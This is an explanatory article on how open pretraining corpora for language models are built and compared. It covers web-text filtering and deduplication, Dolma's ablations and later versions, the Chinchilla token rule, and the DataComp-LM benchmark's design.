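# Open pretraining corpora and benchmarked data curation: what DataComp-LM and Dolma showed

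## What goes into a pretraining corpus, and why is one hard to compare with another?

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, and it uses most of the text. Developers start with a neural network whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) are random. They run a very large body of writing, the pretraining corpus, through the network in batches, and after each batch they adjust the parameters slightly so that the network predicts the next token a little better. Tuning for conversation or for particular tasks comes afterwards. Tokens are usually words or parts of words, so a corpus has more tokens than words. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports a corpus of 2,318 billion words and 3,059 billion tokens.

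The Allen Institute for AI released Dolma's text together with the software that produced it and the experiments behind some of its curation choices. In the same year, *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) fixed the model, the training recipe and the tests so that researchers could vary only the data. Both projects dealt with data curation, which means choosing, cleaning, deduplicating and mixing text to make a training set. Many groups had curated web text before 2024, but nobody could say with much confidence whose curation worked best.

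### From web page to training text

Nearly every open corpus starts from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2007 and gives the archive away. It releases a new snapshot roughly every month. The November 2026 snapshot contains 2.2 billion pages, or 382 TiB of uncompressed content. Snapshots overlap a great deal. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), only 479 million of the 2.10 billion pages in that month's crawl were at addresses the crawler had never visited before. Anyone who pools several snapshots therefore collects many copies of the same page.

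Each snapshot includes WARC files, which hold the raw response from the web server, including the HTML, and WET files, which hold plain text that Common Crawl has already extracted from the HTML (*Web Archiving File Formats Explained*, 2024). The WET files are much smaller, at 5.69 TiB compressed against 82.68 TiB for the WARC files in June 2026, and users don't have to extract the text themselves. But WET text can include navigation menus, because they are part of the body of an HTML page. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, got cleaner text by extracting it from the raw pages, and Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, rejected WET files because they found menus, ads and other irrelevant text in them.

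The RefinedWeb pipeline is a useful example because Penedo and colleagues reported how much text survived each stage. They filtered by web address first, since this takes very little compute, dropping pages on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and pages whose addresses contained too many suspicious words. Next they ran an extraction program, trafilatura, over the raw HTML to keep the main content of each page. A small language classifier then scored every document, and they kept only those whose best-matching language was English with a score of at least 0.65. This left 48% of the original documents.

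The team then applied heuristic filters, which are hand-written rules. They removed documents that repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases too often, and documents with unusual lengths or symbol-to-word ratios, since much machine-generated spam consists of keyword lists and strings of special characters. They also deleted stray lines such as "3 likes" counters and navigation buttons, and discarded the whole document if these deletions removed more than 5% of it. After this filtering, 23% remained.

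Rules like these are sometimes less neutral than they look. C4, an earlier corpus, excluded any document containing a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that the list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. It also tended to exclude long documents, which have more chances to contain a listed word. By the paper's count, the list removed 30 million of 395 million documents but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, so the discarded documents were on average more than three times as long as those kept.

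The next stage is deduplication, which matters because repeated text pushes a model towards memorizing passages instead of learning patterns that generalize. Penedo and colleagues first used MinHash, which computes a short signature for each document. Similar documents get similar signatures, so near copies can be found without comparing every pair of full texts. They then used an exact method to find long identical passages shared between documents, and finally checked for web addresses that appeared in more than one snapshot. Together these steps roughly halved what was left after the earlier stages, and the whole pipeline removed nearly 90% of the documents in Common Crawl.

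Many pipelines add a quality classifier, a model that scores documents, and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Penedo and colleagues left this step out because it might introduce new biases. Meta's team had used one for the first LLaMA model, training a simple classifier to recognize pages like those Wikipedia cites. Curators may then mix the web text with other sources and repeat the ones they value. Each pass over The Pile, for example, includes three passes over the English Wikipedia. Dolma has the same general stages, plus filters for toxic text and personal information. The last step, tokenization, splits the text into items from a fixed vocabulary.

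### The open corpora before 2024

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, dates from 2020 and comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. Its filters cut 1.4 trillion tokens of English web text to 156 billion. Its makers published only scripts for recreating it. Dodge and colleagues released a copy for download because running the scripts cost thousands of dollars.

The Pile, from the volunteer research group EleutherAI, is 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources. Filtered Common Crawl pages make up 18% of it, and the rest includes biomedical papers, books, computer code, court opinions and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Gao and colleagues chose this mix because they believed that diverse, high-quality sources give a model broader abilities than web text does.

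RefinedWeb was built to challenge that view. It contains only web text, about five trillion tokens, of which the Falcon team released 600 billion.

*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes two datasets of that name. The first has 1.2 trillion tokens and copies the seven-source mixture used to train the first LLaMA model as closely as the published description allowed. The second has more than 100 trillion tokens of raw text in five languages, taken from 84 Common Crawl snapshots. The team also published 46 quality measurements per document for a large part of the second dataset, so that users could do their own filtering.

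Even the sizes of these corpora are hard to compare. Dodge and colleagues report that C4 has 156 billion tokens, Li and colleagues 160 billion, Soldaini and colleagues 175 billion, and Penedo and colleagues about 360 billion. Different tokenizers can explain the smaller gaps, but probably not the jump to 360 billion.

### Why most developers stopped describing their data

According to Quartz, the 2020 report on GPT-3 listed the model's data sources, including Wikipedia at roughly 3%. For GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose even the size of the dataset. *OpenAI* (2024), a page of transparency scores from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the company zero for disclosing dataset size and quotes its reason: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

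Most developers who let anyone download their models release only the weights (the trained parameters), not the training data. Li and colleagues note that the training sets of Llama, Mistral and Gemma are not public, and that the documentation describes them coarsely if at all. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found training data to be among the most opaque topics. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the two years are not directly comparable because many of the indicators were rewritten and the list of companies changed. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30.

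Competition explains part of this, but copyright probably explains more, especially for anyone who might publish the text itself. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), which grew out of a meeting that Mozilla and EleutherAI convened, lists the threat of litigation as a common reason that companies and public-interest developers alike say little about their data. Books3, a collection of books copied from a private file-sharing site, supplied 12% of The Pile. Weber and colleagues included it in RedPajama and later removed it, and Soldaini and colleagues kept it out of Dolma because of the court cases around it. Anthropic settled one copyright suit, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion.

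A narrower legal obstacle is that the EU's exceptions for text and data mining let developers copy protected works for training but not post them online, as a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* points out. A European developer could therefore legally train on a corpus without being allowed to share it.

None of this prevents a developer from summarizing its data, which the EU's AI Act has required since August 2025. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no such summary, while the small teams behind the open models SmolLM and Apertus had. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* speculates that the large developers may not want to admit that they all pretrain on much the same public text.

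### Why a higher score does not show better data

When a model trained on corpus A beats a model trained on corpus B, the result is usually weak evidence that A is the better corpus, because the two models are likely to differ in other ways. They may differ in size, number of training tokens, learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), or the tests and scoring methods used to evaluate them.

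Differences other than the corpus can easily be large enough to affect a comparison. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which were trained with the same amount of computation on the same collection of text in slightly different proportions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. The main difference was that Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, whereas Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The optimizer and tokenizer also differed slightly. If the two models had come from different companies with differently named corpora, readers could easily have credited the data with the 7.6-point gap.

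Weber and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on RedPajama, their copy of the LLaMA mixture, and it scored 4.1 points below Llama-7B on a standard set of tests. The copy was inexact because the LLaMA report left out details such as which Common Crawl snapshots Meta had used. They also trained on an older supercomputer whose chips did not support the usual number format, which forced them to lower the learning rate. They suspected both causes but could not tell how much each contributed to the gap. Their smaller model beat other open models of similar size by 3 to 5 points, but it was trained on 800 billion tokens, compared with 300 to 420 billion for the others, so its lead may not be due to the data mixture.

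An ablation estimates the effect of one choice by changing it and holding everything else fixed. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained one model on a baseline dataset and an identical model, in the same way, on a dataset with one curation decision changed, then gave both the same tests. A poor learning rate or architecture affects both models, so its effect largely cancels out, and the remaining difference comes from the data and from noise between training runs. This assumes that the shared training recipe suits both datasets about equally well, which researchers can check but should not take for granted.

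Ablations take a lot of compute because each decision requires training a separate model. Soldaini and colleagues used models with 1.2 billion parameters and stopped training each one after 150 billion tokens. An ablation therefore gives a clear result only for the model size and training length the researchers chose.

### How many tokens a model needs

For training length there is a standard rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, and it comes from the same work as Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with different numbers of parameters N and training tokens D, and asked which combination gave the lowest loss (the error in predicting the next token) for a fixed amount of computation. One of their three methods fitted the loss to the formula

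L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the error that even a perfect model would make, the second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for training it on too little text. Computation is roughly C = 6ND, so with C fixed, a larger model means fewer tokens. All three methods put the best compromise close to N and D both growing as the square root of C. That makes their ratio nearly constant. The estimates were 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one of 10 billion.

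Setting D = 20N gives C = 120N², or N = √(C/120). Training Gopher took 5.76 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. With that much computation, the formula gives a model of about 69 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's 70 billion. For a model of 6.9 billion parameters, a size Li and colleagues use in DCLM, the rule gives 20 × 6.9 billion = 138 billion tokens, and training takes about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations.

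Moderate departures from the recommended number of tokens per parameter do little harm. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a report on a family of open models, fits a curve to the Chinchilla results. Its formula implies that, with the same computation, training at twice or half the recommended ratio raises the loss by only about 0.3%, and being off by a factor of four raises it by about 1.1%.

The rule identifies how to reach a given loss with the least training compute, not when a model stops improving. A developer who wants a small model that takes little compute to run may reasonably train it for much longer than the rule suggests, and Soldaini and colleagues cite Llama 2 as evidence that extra tokens still help.

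For curation, the rule is mainly useful for estimating how much text a model of a given size needs. C4 has just about enough to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model without repeating anything. A model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would need 3.5 trillion tokens, which Penedo and colleagues put at ten times the size of the largest public English datasets of the time. The rule also limits how strict a filter can be. Keeping only the best tenth of a pool and training on 138 billion tokens without repeats requires a pool of about 1.4 trillion tokens.

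## How was Dolma built, and which of its choices were tested?

Soldaini and colleagues chose Dolma's size, three trillion tokens, with a rule of 20 tokens per parameter in mind. By that rule, the corpus would be enough for a model of about 150 billion parameters, although the first main version of OLMo, the model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) was building the corpus for, had only 7 billion. Ai2 began work on OLMo in March 2023 and wanted to publish the model together with its training text. Soldaini (2023) announced the first release of the corpus in *Ai2 Dolma* that August, half a year before the model was released. The 2024 paper describes version 1.6 of the corpus.

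The team had four goals. It wanted Dolma to resemble the corpora behind existing models, as far as outsiders knew them, so that research on Dolma would apply to those models too, and it kept only English text for the same reason. Where the known recipes disagreed or left something out, it planned to run experiments and keep whichever option scored best. It wanted the corpus to hold two to three trillion tokens. It also planned to break with common practice where a public release required it, for example by removing personal information, which earlier recipes rarely mention. The experiments therefore mostly cover choices that the known recipes left open. Much of the rest, including most of the deduplication, follows precedent.

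Common Crawl supplies four fifths of the tokens:

| Source | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl web pages | 3,734 | 2,479 | 81.0% |
| GitHub code | 210 | 411 | 13.4% |
| Reddit posts | 377 | 89 | 2.9% |
| Semantic Scholar papers | 38.8 | 70 | 2.3% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.056 | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0.1% |
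| Total | 4,367 | 3,059 | 100% |

Most of the non-web sources needed little processing. The code comes from the Stack, an already deduplicated collection of permissively licensed GitHub repositories, and the papers come from peS2o, a cleaned set of about 40 million open-access articles that the team used unchanged. The team dropped Wikipedia pages of 25 words or fewer, which were mostly template pages or parsing errors. It also ran C4 through its own web pipeline and added the result to the web text. This may explain part of a discrepancy in the paper, which gives the web portion as 2.48 trillion tokens in one place and 2.28 trillion in another.

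### From 175 terabytes to the final web text

The Dolma toolkit, software that Ai2 released with the data, divides curation into two operations. Filtering scores units of text, such as documents or sentences, and deletes or replaces those that fail. Mixing combines files and can repeat valued sources or remove duplicates.

The toolkit finds duplicates with a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. Several hash functions map each piece of text to positions in the row. If all of those positions already hold a one, the text is almost certainly a duplicate; otherwise, the program sets them to one. This takes a single pass and much less memory than storing the text, though it occasionally discards new text. The same filter can detect contamination if the user loads the test questions first. When the team used the toolkit to copy C4's recipe, filtering took 122 processor hours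 per terabyte. At that rate, one rented server with 192 virtual processors could filter Dolma's 200 TB of raw files in about five days.

The team took Dolma's web text from 25 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023. It downloaded only as much as it expected to need, assuming that cleaning would shrink the text at least tenfold. The team first ran CCNet, an existing pipeline that Meta had also used for LLaMA. CCNet kept pages with an English score of at least 0.5, which removed 61.7% of the data by size. It then deleted paragraphs that recurred within small groups of files, which removed about 70% of all paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation elements. Together, the two steps cut the text from 175.1 TB to 27.7 TB.

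Next, the team kept only one copy of each web address, which removed 53.2% of the documents. Dropping exact copies of documents at different addresses removed 14.9% of the remainder, leaving about 40% of the documents that had come out of CCNet. These steps take little compute, and doing them early left the slower filters with less to process. The team removed repeated paragraphs, such as a byline that appears under every article by one author, last, after the quality and toxicity filters, because deleting paragraphs can break up a document and make it harder to judge. These repeats made up 18.7% of paragraphs.

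All of these steps after CCNet detect exact copies. RefinedWeb's pipeline also used MinHash to find near copies, but Dolma's web pipeline had no comparable step until version 1.7.

### How the team tested its choices

The team trained each 1.2-billion-parameter ablation model on 150 billion tokens, about six times what the Chinchilla rule recommends for that size. However, they had planned the learning rate schedule for roughly 200 billion tokens, so every model stopped training while its learning rate was still falling. This affects all the models alike, but it's a reason not to treat their scores as those of finished models.

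The tests were eight sets of questions, four of them on school science (SciQ, OpenBookQA, and the easy and hard parts of ARC). BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, PIQA asks about everyday physical tasks, WinoGrande asks which of two things a sentence refers to, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. Instead of having the model write an answer, the evaluation harness counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. The team also tracked perplexity on text from many kinds of source.

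These tests are fairly limited evidence for decisions about a three-trillion-token corpus. Soldaini and colleagues concede that choices that help a one-billion-parameter model may not matter for larger ones, and that their tests cover only some uses of language models. Ai2 later dropped one of the eight benchmarks, BoolQ, because models tended to swing between giving the more common answer and the rarer one (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The Dolma paper's main text also mostly reports its ablations as HellaSwag curves and describes the differences as better or worse, so readers have to estimate the size of each effect by eye.

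### What the ablations found

For the web text, the team compared two published sets of heuristic filters, the one DeepMind wrote for Gopher's data and the one used for C4, with unfiltered text as the baseline. One C4 rule, which drops paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, did better on its own than either full set. Since C4's full set includes that rule, its other rules seem to have made the results worse overall. Combining the punctuation rule with Gopher's rules worked best, and Dolma uses that combination. The punctuation rule marked 22.7% of characters for removal, and Gopher's rules marked 15.2%.

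To filter toxic text, the team trained two small classifiers on a public dataset of labelled comments, one to detect hate speech and one to detect sexual or otherwise "NSFW" material. The pipeline scores each sentence and deletes those above a threshold. Most scores are close to 0 or 1, so the team tried two very different thresholds. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text. A threshold of 0.0004, where almost any sign of toxicity is enough, removed 29.1% to 34.9%.

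Models trained on text that passed the strict toxicity filter generally scored better, but the team used the looser threshold because it had downloaded a limited amount of Common Crawl, and the strict filter would have left Dolma short of its target size. To the team's surprise, the quality, toxicity and deduplication steps mostly removed different text, so their losses added up. With no overlap, the heuristic rules and the strict toxicity filter would together remove roughly 70% of the text, compared with about 45% under the looser threshold. Soldaini and colleagues planned to start from more of Common Crawl next time and filter it more strictly.

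I would not read this result as showing that toxic text makes a model worse at science questions.

A filter that deletes a third of the web must delete a lot of harmless writing, and the gain may come from removing badly written pages that happen to score slightly above zero. Soldaini and colleagues note that classifiers of this kind also have a record of discriminating against minority groups, much as C4's word list did.

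The personal-data filter covers email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. A trained model would have been too slow for a corpus of this size, so the team wrote text patterns, which are faster but somewhat less accurate. The pipeline replaces each match with a placeholder in documents with five or fewer matches (0.02% of documents) and deletes documents with more (0.001%). Neither replacement nor deletion changed test scores, which is unsurprising given how little text was affected. The ablation measured only performance, so it doesn't show whether the filter protects privacy.

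Reddit discussions are trees of replies, which can be turned into running text in several ways. The team compared treating every post and comment as its own document, joining the comments of a thread into a dialogue, and putting the original post and all its comments into one document. Separate documents worked best. Soldaini and colleagues suspect that the artificial formatting needed to join the pieces hurt the other two, though they didn't test this. They also dropped comments under 500 characters or with fewer than three votes, and everything from 26,123 banned or pornographic forums.

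The team found that filtering code with the rules from StarCoder, a family of code models, as well as those from RedPajama lowered perplexity on code and raised scores on the general tests. StarCoder's rules remove, among other things, repositories with few GitHub stars and files with too few or too many comments.

Finally, the team combined the web filters one by one, and each addition improved the results. It then trained a model, OLMo-1B, on Dolma and compared it with TinyLlama, which is similar in size and was trained on about as many tokens. OLMo-1B averaged 60.3 on the eight tests and TinyLlama 59.4, with OLMo-1B ahead on four. Because the two models differ in more than their data, the 0.9-point gap is weak evidence of Dolma's quality, though it suggests that nothing had gone badly wrong. StableLM 2, trained on two trillion tokens for two epochs, averaged 66.5.

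### Why Dolma had no quality classifier, and how that changed

Soldaini and colleagues chose not to use a quality classifier on the web text. They based this choice on arguments the Gopher and Falcon teams had made against such filters, including the Falcon team's worry about new biases, and did not run an ablation to test it. They also disliked the word "quality" because, in their view, the filters developers use, including Dolma's hand-written rules, select text by inherently ideological criteria.

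However, one of the Dolma paper's own findings suggests that a model-based filter could pick up something the heuristic filters missed. CCNet includes a small language model that sorts pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. It put 21.9% of the pages in the most similar group, 28.5% in the middle and 49.6% in the least similar. The heuristic filters left these proportions unchanged, so they removed text more or less regardless of its resemblance to Wikipedia.

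In April 2024, Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* introduced Dolma 1.7, which added a quality classifier built with fastText, a simple and very fast text-classification tool. Ai2 trained the classifier on about 25 GB of text. The examples of good text included Wikipedia, pages that Wikipedia cites, scientific papers, Project Gutenberg books, mathematical web pages and OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers. The examples of bad text were random Common Crawl pages, adult sites and fake-news sites.

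Ai2 also added a step to remove near copies. For each paragraph, it measured the fraction of 13-word sequences that recurred across three web corpora (Dolma's own Common Crawl text, RefinedWeb and C4). It deleted documents whose average score, weighted by paragraph length, exceeded 0.3, then deleted paragraphs scoring above 0.8 from the remaining documents. This removed 48% of the tokens in Dolma's Common Crawl text, against 12% in RefinedWeb and 10% in C4, so exact matching had apparently left a lot of repetition.

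Ai2 also changed its sources. It replaced the code collection with StarCoder's, which makes up 15.4% of the new version. Another 10.4% is specialized material such as Stack Exchange, mathematical web pages and Flan, a large collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. The whole collection has 2.3 trillion tokens, and Ai2's recommended mixture uses 1.7 trillion.

### How much of OLMo 1.7's gain came from the data?

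DataComp-LM lists MMLU scores of 28.4 for the first OLMo 7B and 54.0 for OLMo 1.7–7B. Random guessing would score 25, so the first model did barely better than chance. The Dolma paper describes Dolma 1.7 as a significant improvement "holding the model constant", citing Ai2's announcement of OLMo 1.7.

Ai2's announcement doesn't show how much of the 25.6-point gain came from the new corpus, because it includes no result for a model in which only the data changed. Ai2 attributes the higher scores to better data, a new two-stage training procedure and architecture improvements. It also doubled the length of text the model can take in at once, from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The 25.6 points are an upper limit on the corpus's contribution only if the other changes did no harm, and the contribution could be much smaller.

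The two-stage procedure is hard to classify because it is partly a data choice. Ai2 first trained the model on two trillion tokens of Dolma 1.7, stopping while the learning rate was still high. It then trained the model on 50 billion more tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. This second stage used all of the Wikipedia, Flan and mathematical web text, and none of Ai2's own Common Crawl text.

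Flan may account for a good part of the jump. Ettinger and colleagues report that such task data tends to affect test results strongly enough to confound experiments on other sources, and that models trained with little compute often score at chance on multiple-choice questions. A model that has learned many of the facts in MMLU but can't handle the format would gain a lot from a few billion tokens of worked tasks. If that is what happened, the classifier and deduplication account for less of the jump than a comparison of the two scores would suggest.

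### From OLMo 2 to Dolma 3

Ai2 kept the two-stage approach. According to its *OLMo Release notes* (2024), Ai2 released OLMoE in September 2024 after training it on five trillion tokens. The model activates only about one billion of its seven billion parameters at a time. Ai2 released OLMo 2 that November. For its pretraining mix, Ai2 took the web text from DCLM-Baseline instead of its own pipeline, and it made a separate mix, Dolmino, for the second stage. Dolmino included 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics that Ai2 had generated to improve scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

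Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 7B* lists a nine-point gain on MMLU over "the original OLMo 7B". The comparison is probably with a later version such as OLMo 1.7, since OLMo 2 7B scores between 53 and 73 on MMLU's four subject groups, far more than nine points above the original's 28.4. During this work Ai2 also settled on a fixed suite of 20 tests and held some back until it had finished developing the model, which makes it harder to accidentally tune the data to the tests.

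Olmo 3 appeared in November 2025 in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Its pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, comes in two forms, a pool of cleaned text and the mix that the models trained on:

| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
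| GitHub code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers with LaTeX notation | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

For sources with more tokens in the mix than in the pool, the models saw the same text repeatedly, about three times for code and more than four times for mathematical pages. Ai2 set the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and using their results to predict which mixture would do best.

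For the web data, Ettinger and colleagues reused the text that Li and colleagues had extracted for DCLM-Pool and ran the same extraction program on newer snapshots. Their heuristic filters closely follow DCLM's and cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near copies left 9.8 billion, fewer than 4% of the original documents. A last step deleted long passages that appeared more than once, which removed 14% of the remaining text.

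The quality classifier is also partly based on DCLM's. It uses the same examples of good text, OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 (questions and plain-language answers from Reddit), and adds two collections of chatbot conversations. DCLM keeps one copy of every document that scores above a cut-off, but Ettinger and colleagues found that repeating the highest-scoring documents works better when text is scarce. In a test that built a 250-billion-token mix from a pool of one trillion tokens, several copies of the top 5% plus single copies of other good documents beat a single copy of the top quarter. For Dolma 3, they let documents repeat up to seven times.

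The new PDF collection used a more careful filter for personal data than the pattern matching of 2023. One language model checked the first page of each document for sensitive details, and a smaller one classified the document by type. The team wanted to keep a conference paper that names its authors' employers, but not a bank statement with the same information. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

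For the second stage, now called midtraining, Ai2 developed a kind of ablation that takes less compute. It continues training an existing model on five billion tokens from a candidate source mixed with five billion tokens of web text, then compares the result with the same model trained further on ten billion tokens of web text alone. One candidate, a set of Reddit discussions that a language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions, raised the MMLU score by three points. Ai2 left out four of five kinds of synthetic text in an Nvidia dataset because they did worse than ordinary web pages. Some of the gains are narrower than they look. For example, one mathematics source raised the score on a test called MATH by 13.2 points, which is not very surprising because Ai2 generated the source by writing variations on that test's training problems.

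### What models trained on Dolma 3 score

Ettinger and colleagues tested OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 on OlmoBaseEval, a suite of 43 tasks that they group by the ability in question. Average scores before any tuning for conversation were:

| Group of tests | OLMo 2 7B | Olmo 3 7B | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 41.7 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 61.9 |
| Code | 10.4 | 30.7 | 20.5 | 39.7 |
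| Multiple choice, science | 64.6 | 66.4 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| Multiple choice, other | 75.2 | 78.2 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| Other question answering | 72.4 | 72.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in mathematics and code, which Ai2 had favoured in both the pretraining mix and the midtraining data. Some kinds of recall got worse. The 7B model's score fell from 70.8 to 60.4 on Jeopardy questions and from 82.2 to 77.7 on HellaSwag, the test the Dolma paper had relied on most. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, whose training data is not public, scored 67.2 in mathematics and 46.1 in code, still well ahead of Olmo 3 7B.

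This comparison isn't an ablation either, because Olmo 3 also reads text in longer stretches and uses a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, that needs less compute. Changes like these can matter as much as data. Ai2 (2026) reports that Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model with a different architecture, reached Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer tokens. Someone who didn't know the architectures differed might have concluded that Olmo Hybrid's training text was twice as good.

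Ai2's openness lets others check its work. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained Olmo 3 7B at Google from the published data and configurations, and their model matched the original on held-out measures (*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*).

The five newest models in the line, which Ai2 presented in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026, are much smaller, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 pretrained them on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens. The largest averages 56.5 over the five groups of tests in OlmoBaseEval, about the same as SmolLM3 3B, a Hugging Face model trained on more than twice as many tokens. The same average is 52.9 for OLMo 2 7B and 60.5 for Olmo 3 7B. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points.

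## How does DataComp-LM compare datasets, and do small-model results carry over?

Ai2 changed its models, training procedures and data together, so nobody can tell exactly how much of OLMo's improvement came from the data. Li and colleagues designed DCLM so that anyone could compare two datasets using the same model, training procedure and tests.

Most participants have only enough compute to train small models, so DataComp-LM's design is much more useful if the dataset that is best for a small model is also best for a larger one.

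### An earlier contest with images and captions

Li and colleagues took the idea and name of DataComp-LM from DataComp, a 2023 contest for datasets of captioned images. Participants chose the image-text pairs for training CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, while the architecture and training settings stayed fixed.

The researchers' own earlier work, *DataComp* (2023), gave good reason to expect that filtering would matter. A model trained on its unfiltered pool of 1.28 billion image-caption pairs scored 45.9% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Training on only the 30% of pairs whose captions best matched their images, as scored by an existing CLIP model, raised the result to 57.8%. Keeping only the best-matching 10% gave 54.3%, and a random 10% gave 42.6%, not far below the whole pool.

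That contest fixed the amount of training at the equivalent of one pass through the full pool, whatever participants selected. Anyone who kept a tenth of the pairs therefore had to train on each one about ten times. This made strict filters less attractive, since repeated examples teach a model less than new ones. DataComp-LM avoided the problem by making its pools much larger than its training runs.

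### The pool and the five scales

DCLM-Pool holds the text of every Common Crawl snapshot from before 2023, about 200 billion documents or 240 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues extracted the text from the raw HTML and left filtering and deduplication to participants. They did not remove any test questions from the pool, but they published tools for finding overlap between a dataset and the tests, and they ask participants to report what they find.

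Few groups can process all 240 trillion tokens in DCLM-Pool, so DataComp-LM has five competition scales. Each scale fixes the model size and the number of training tokens, and has its own random sample of documents from the pool. A scale's name combines the model size with a multiple of the 20 training tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla rule recommends. At 7B-2x, for example, participants train a model of about seven billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter.

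| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours | Pool size (tokens) | Share of pool needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 469 billion | 1.75% |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 1.64 trillion | 1.76% |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 3.18 trillion | 1.76% |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | 7.85 trillion | 1.76% |
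| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 7,300 | 15.7 trillion | 1.76% |

An H100 hour is one Nvidia H100 chip running for one hour. A server with eight of these chips would finish the smallest run in a little over three hours and the largest in about 38 days.

The last column divides the training tokens by the pool size. This ratio is about 1.75% at every scale, so a participant can discard 98% of the pool and still train without repeating any text.

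Li and colleagues limited the pools in this way because they wanted filters that would also work for large models. If participants at the smallest scale could choose from the largest pool, they would need only 8.2 billion of its 15.7 trillion tokens, or about one in 1,900, and could use an extremely strict filter. A developer who wanted a trillion tokens filtered as strictly would need a pool of about 1,900 trillion tokens, eight times the size of DCLM-Pool.

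Li and colleagues filtered the whole pool of 240 trillion tokens down to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%, to make DCLM-Baseline. A filter that kept the same share of a contest pool would supply only about nine tenths of the tokens needed for training, so the model would see some of the text twice. The shortfall is probably smaller in practice, because a small pool has proportionally fewer duplicates to remove. If a page has one duplicate in DCLM-Pool, a random sample containing the page has about a 0.2% chance of also containing the duplicate at 400M-1x, and about a 6.5% chance at 7B-2x. Many pages have far more copies, but contest results probably still understate the benefit of deduplicating the whole archive.

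DataComp-LM's README, the introductory page that accompanies the code, doesn't always match the paper. It lists the smallest pool as 137 billion tokens, which would raise the share of the pool needed for training to 6%. It also has a scale called 1B-5x where the paper now has 3B-1x. At 1B-5x, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trains on 138 billion tokens, the same amount as the much larger model at 7B-1x. Anyone comparing published DCLM scores should check which version of a scale each group used.

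### Tracks, rules and the leaderboard

The contest has two tracks. In the filtering track, participants build their dataset from the pool for their scale and add no outside text. They may use filtering models that they trained on other data, as Li and colleagues did for DCLM-Baseline's classifier. They may also extract the text again with a different method if they start from the same WARC files. According to the FAQ on DataComp's home page, they can include a document more than once to give extra weight to pages they think are especially good.

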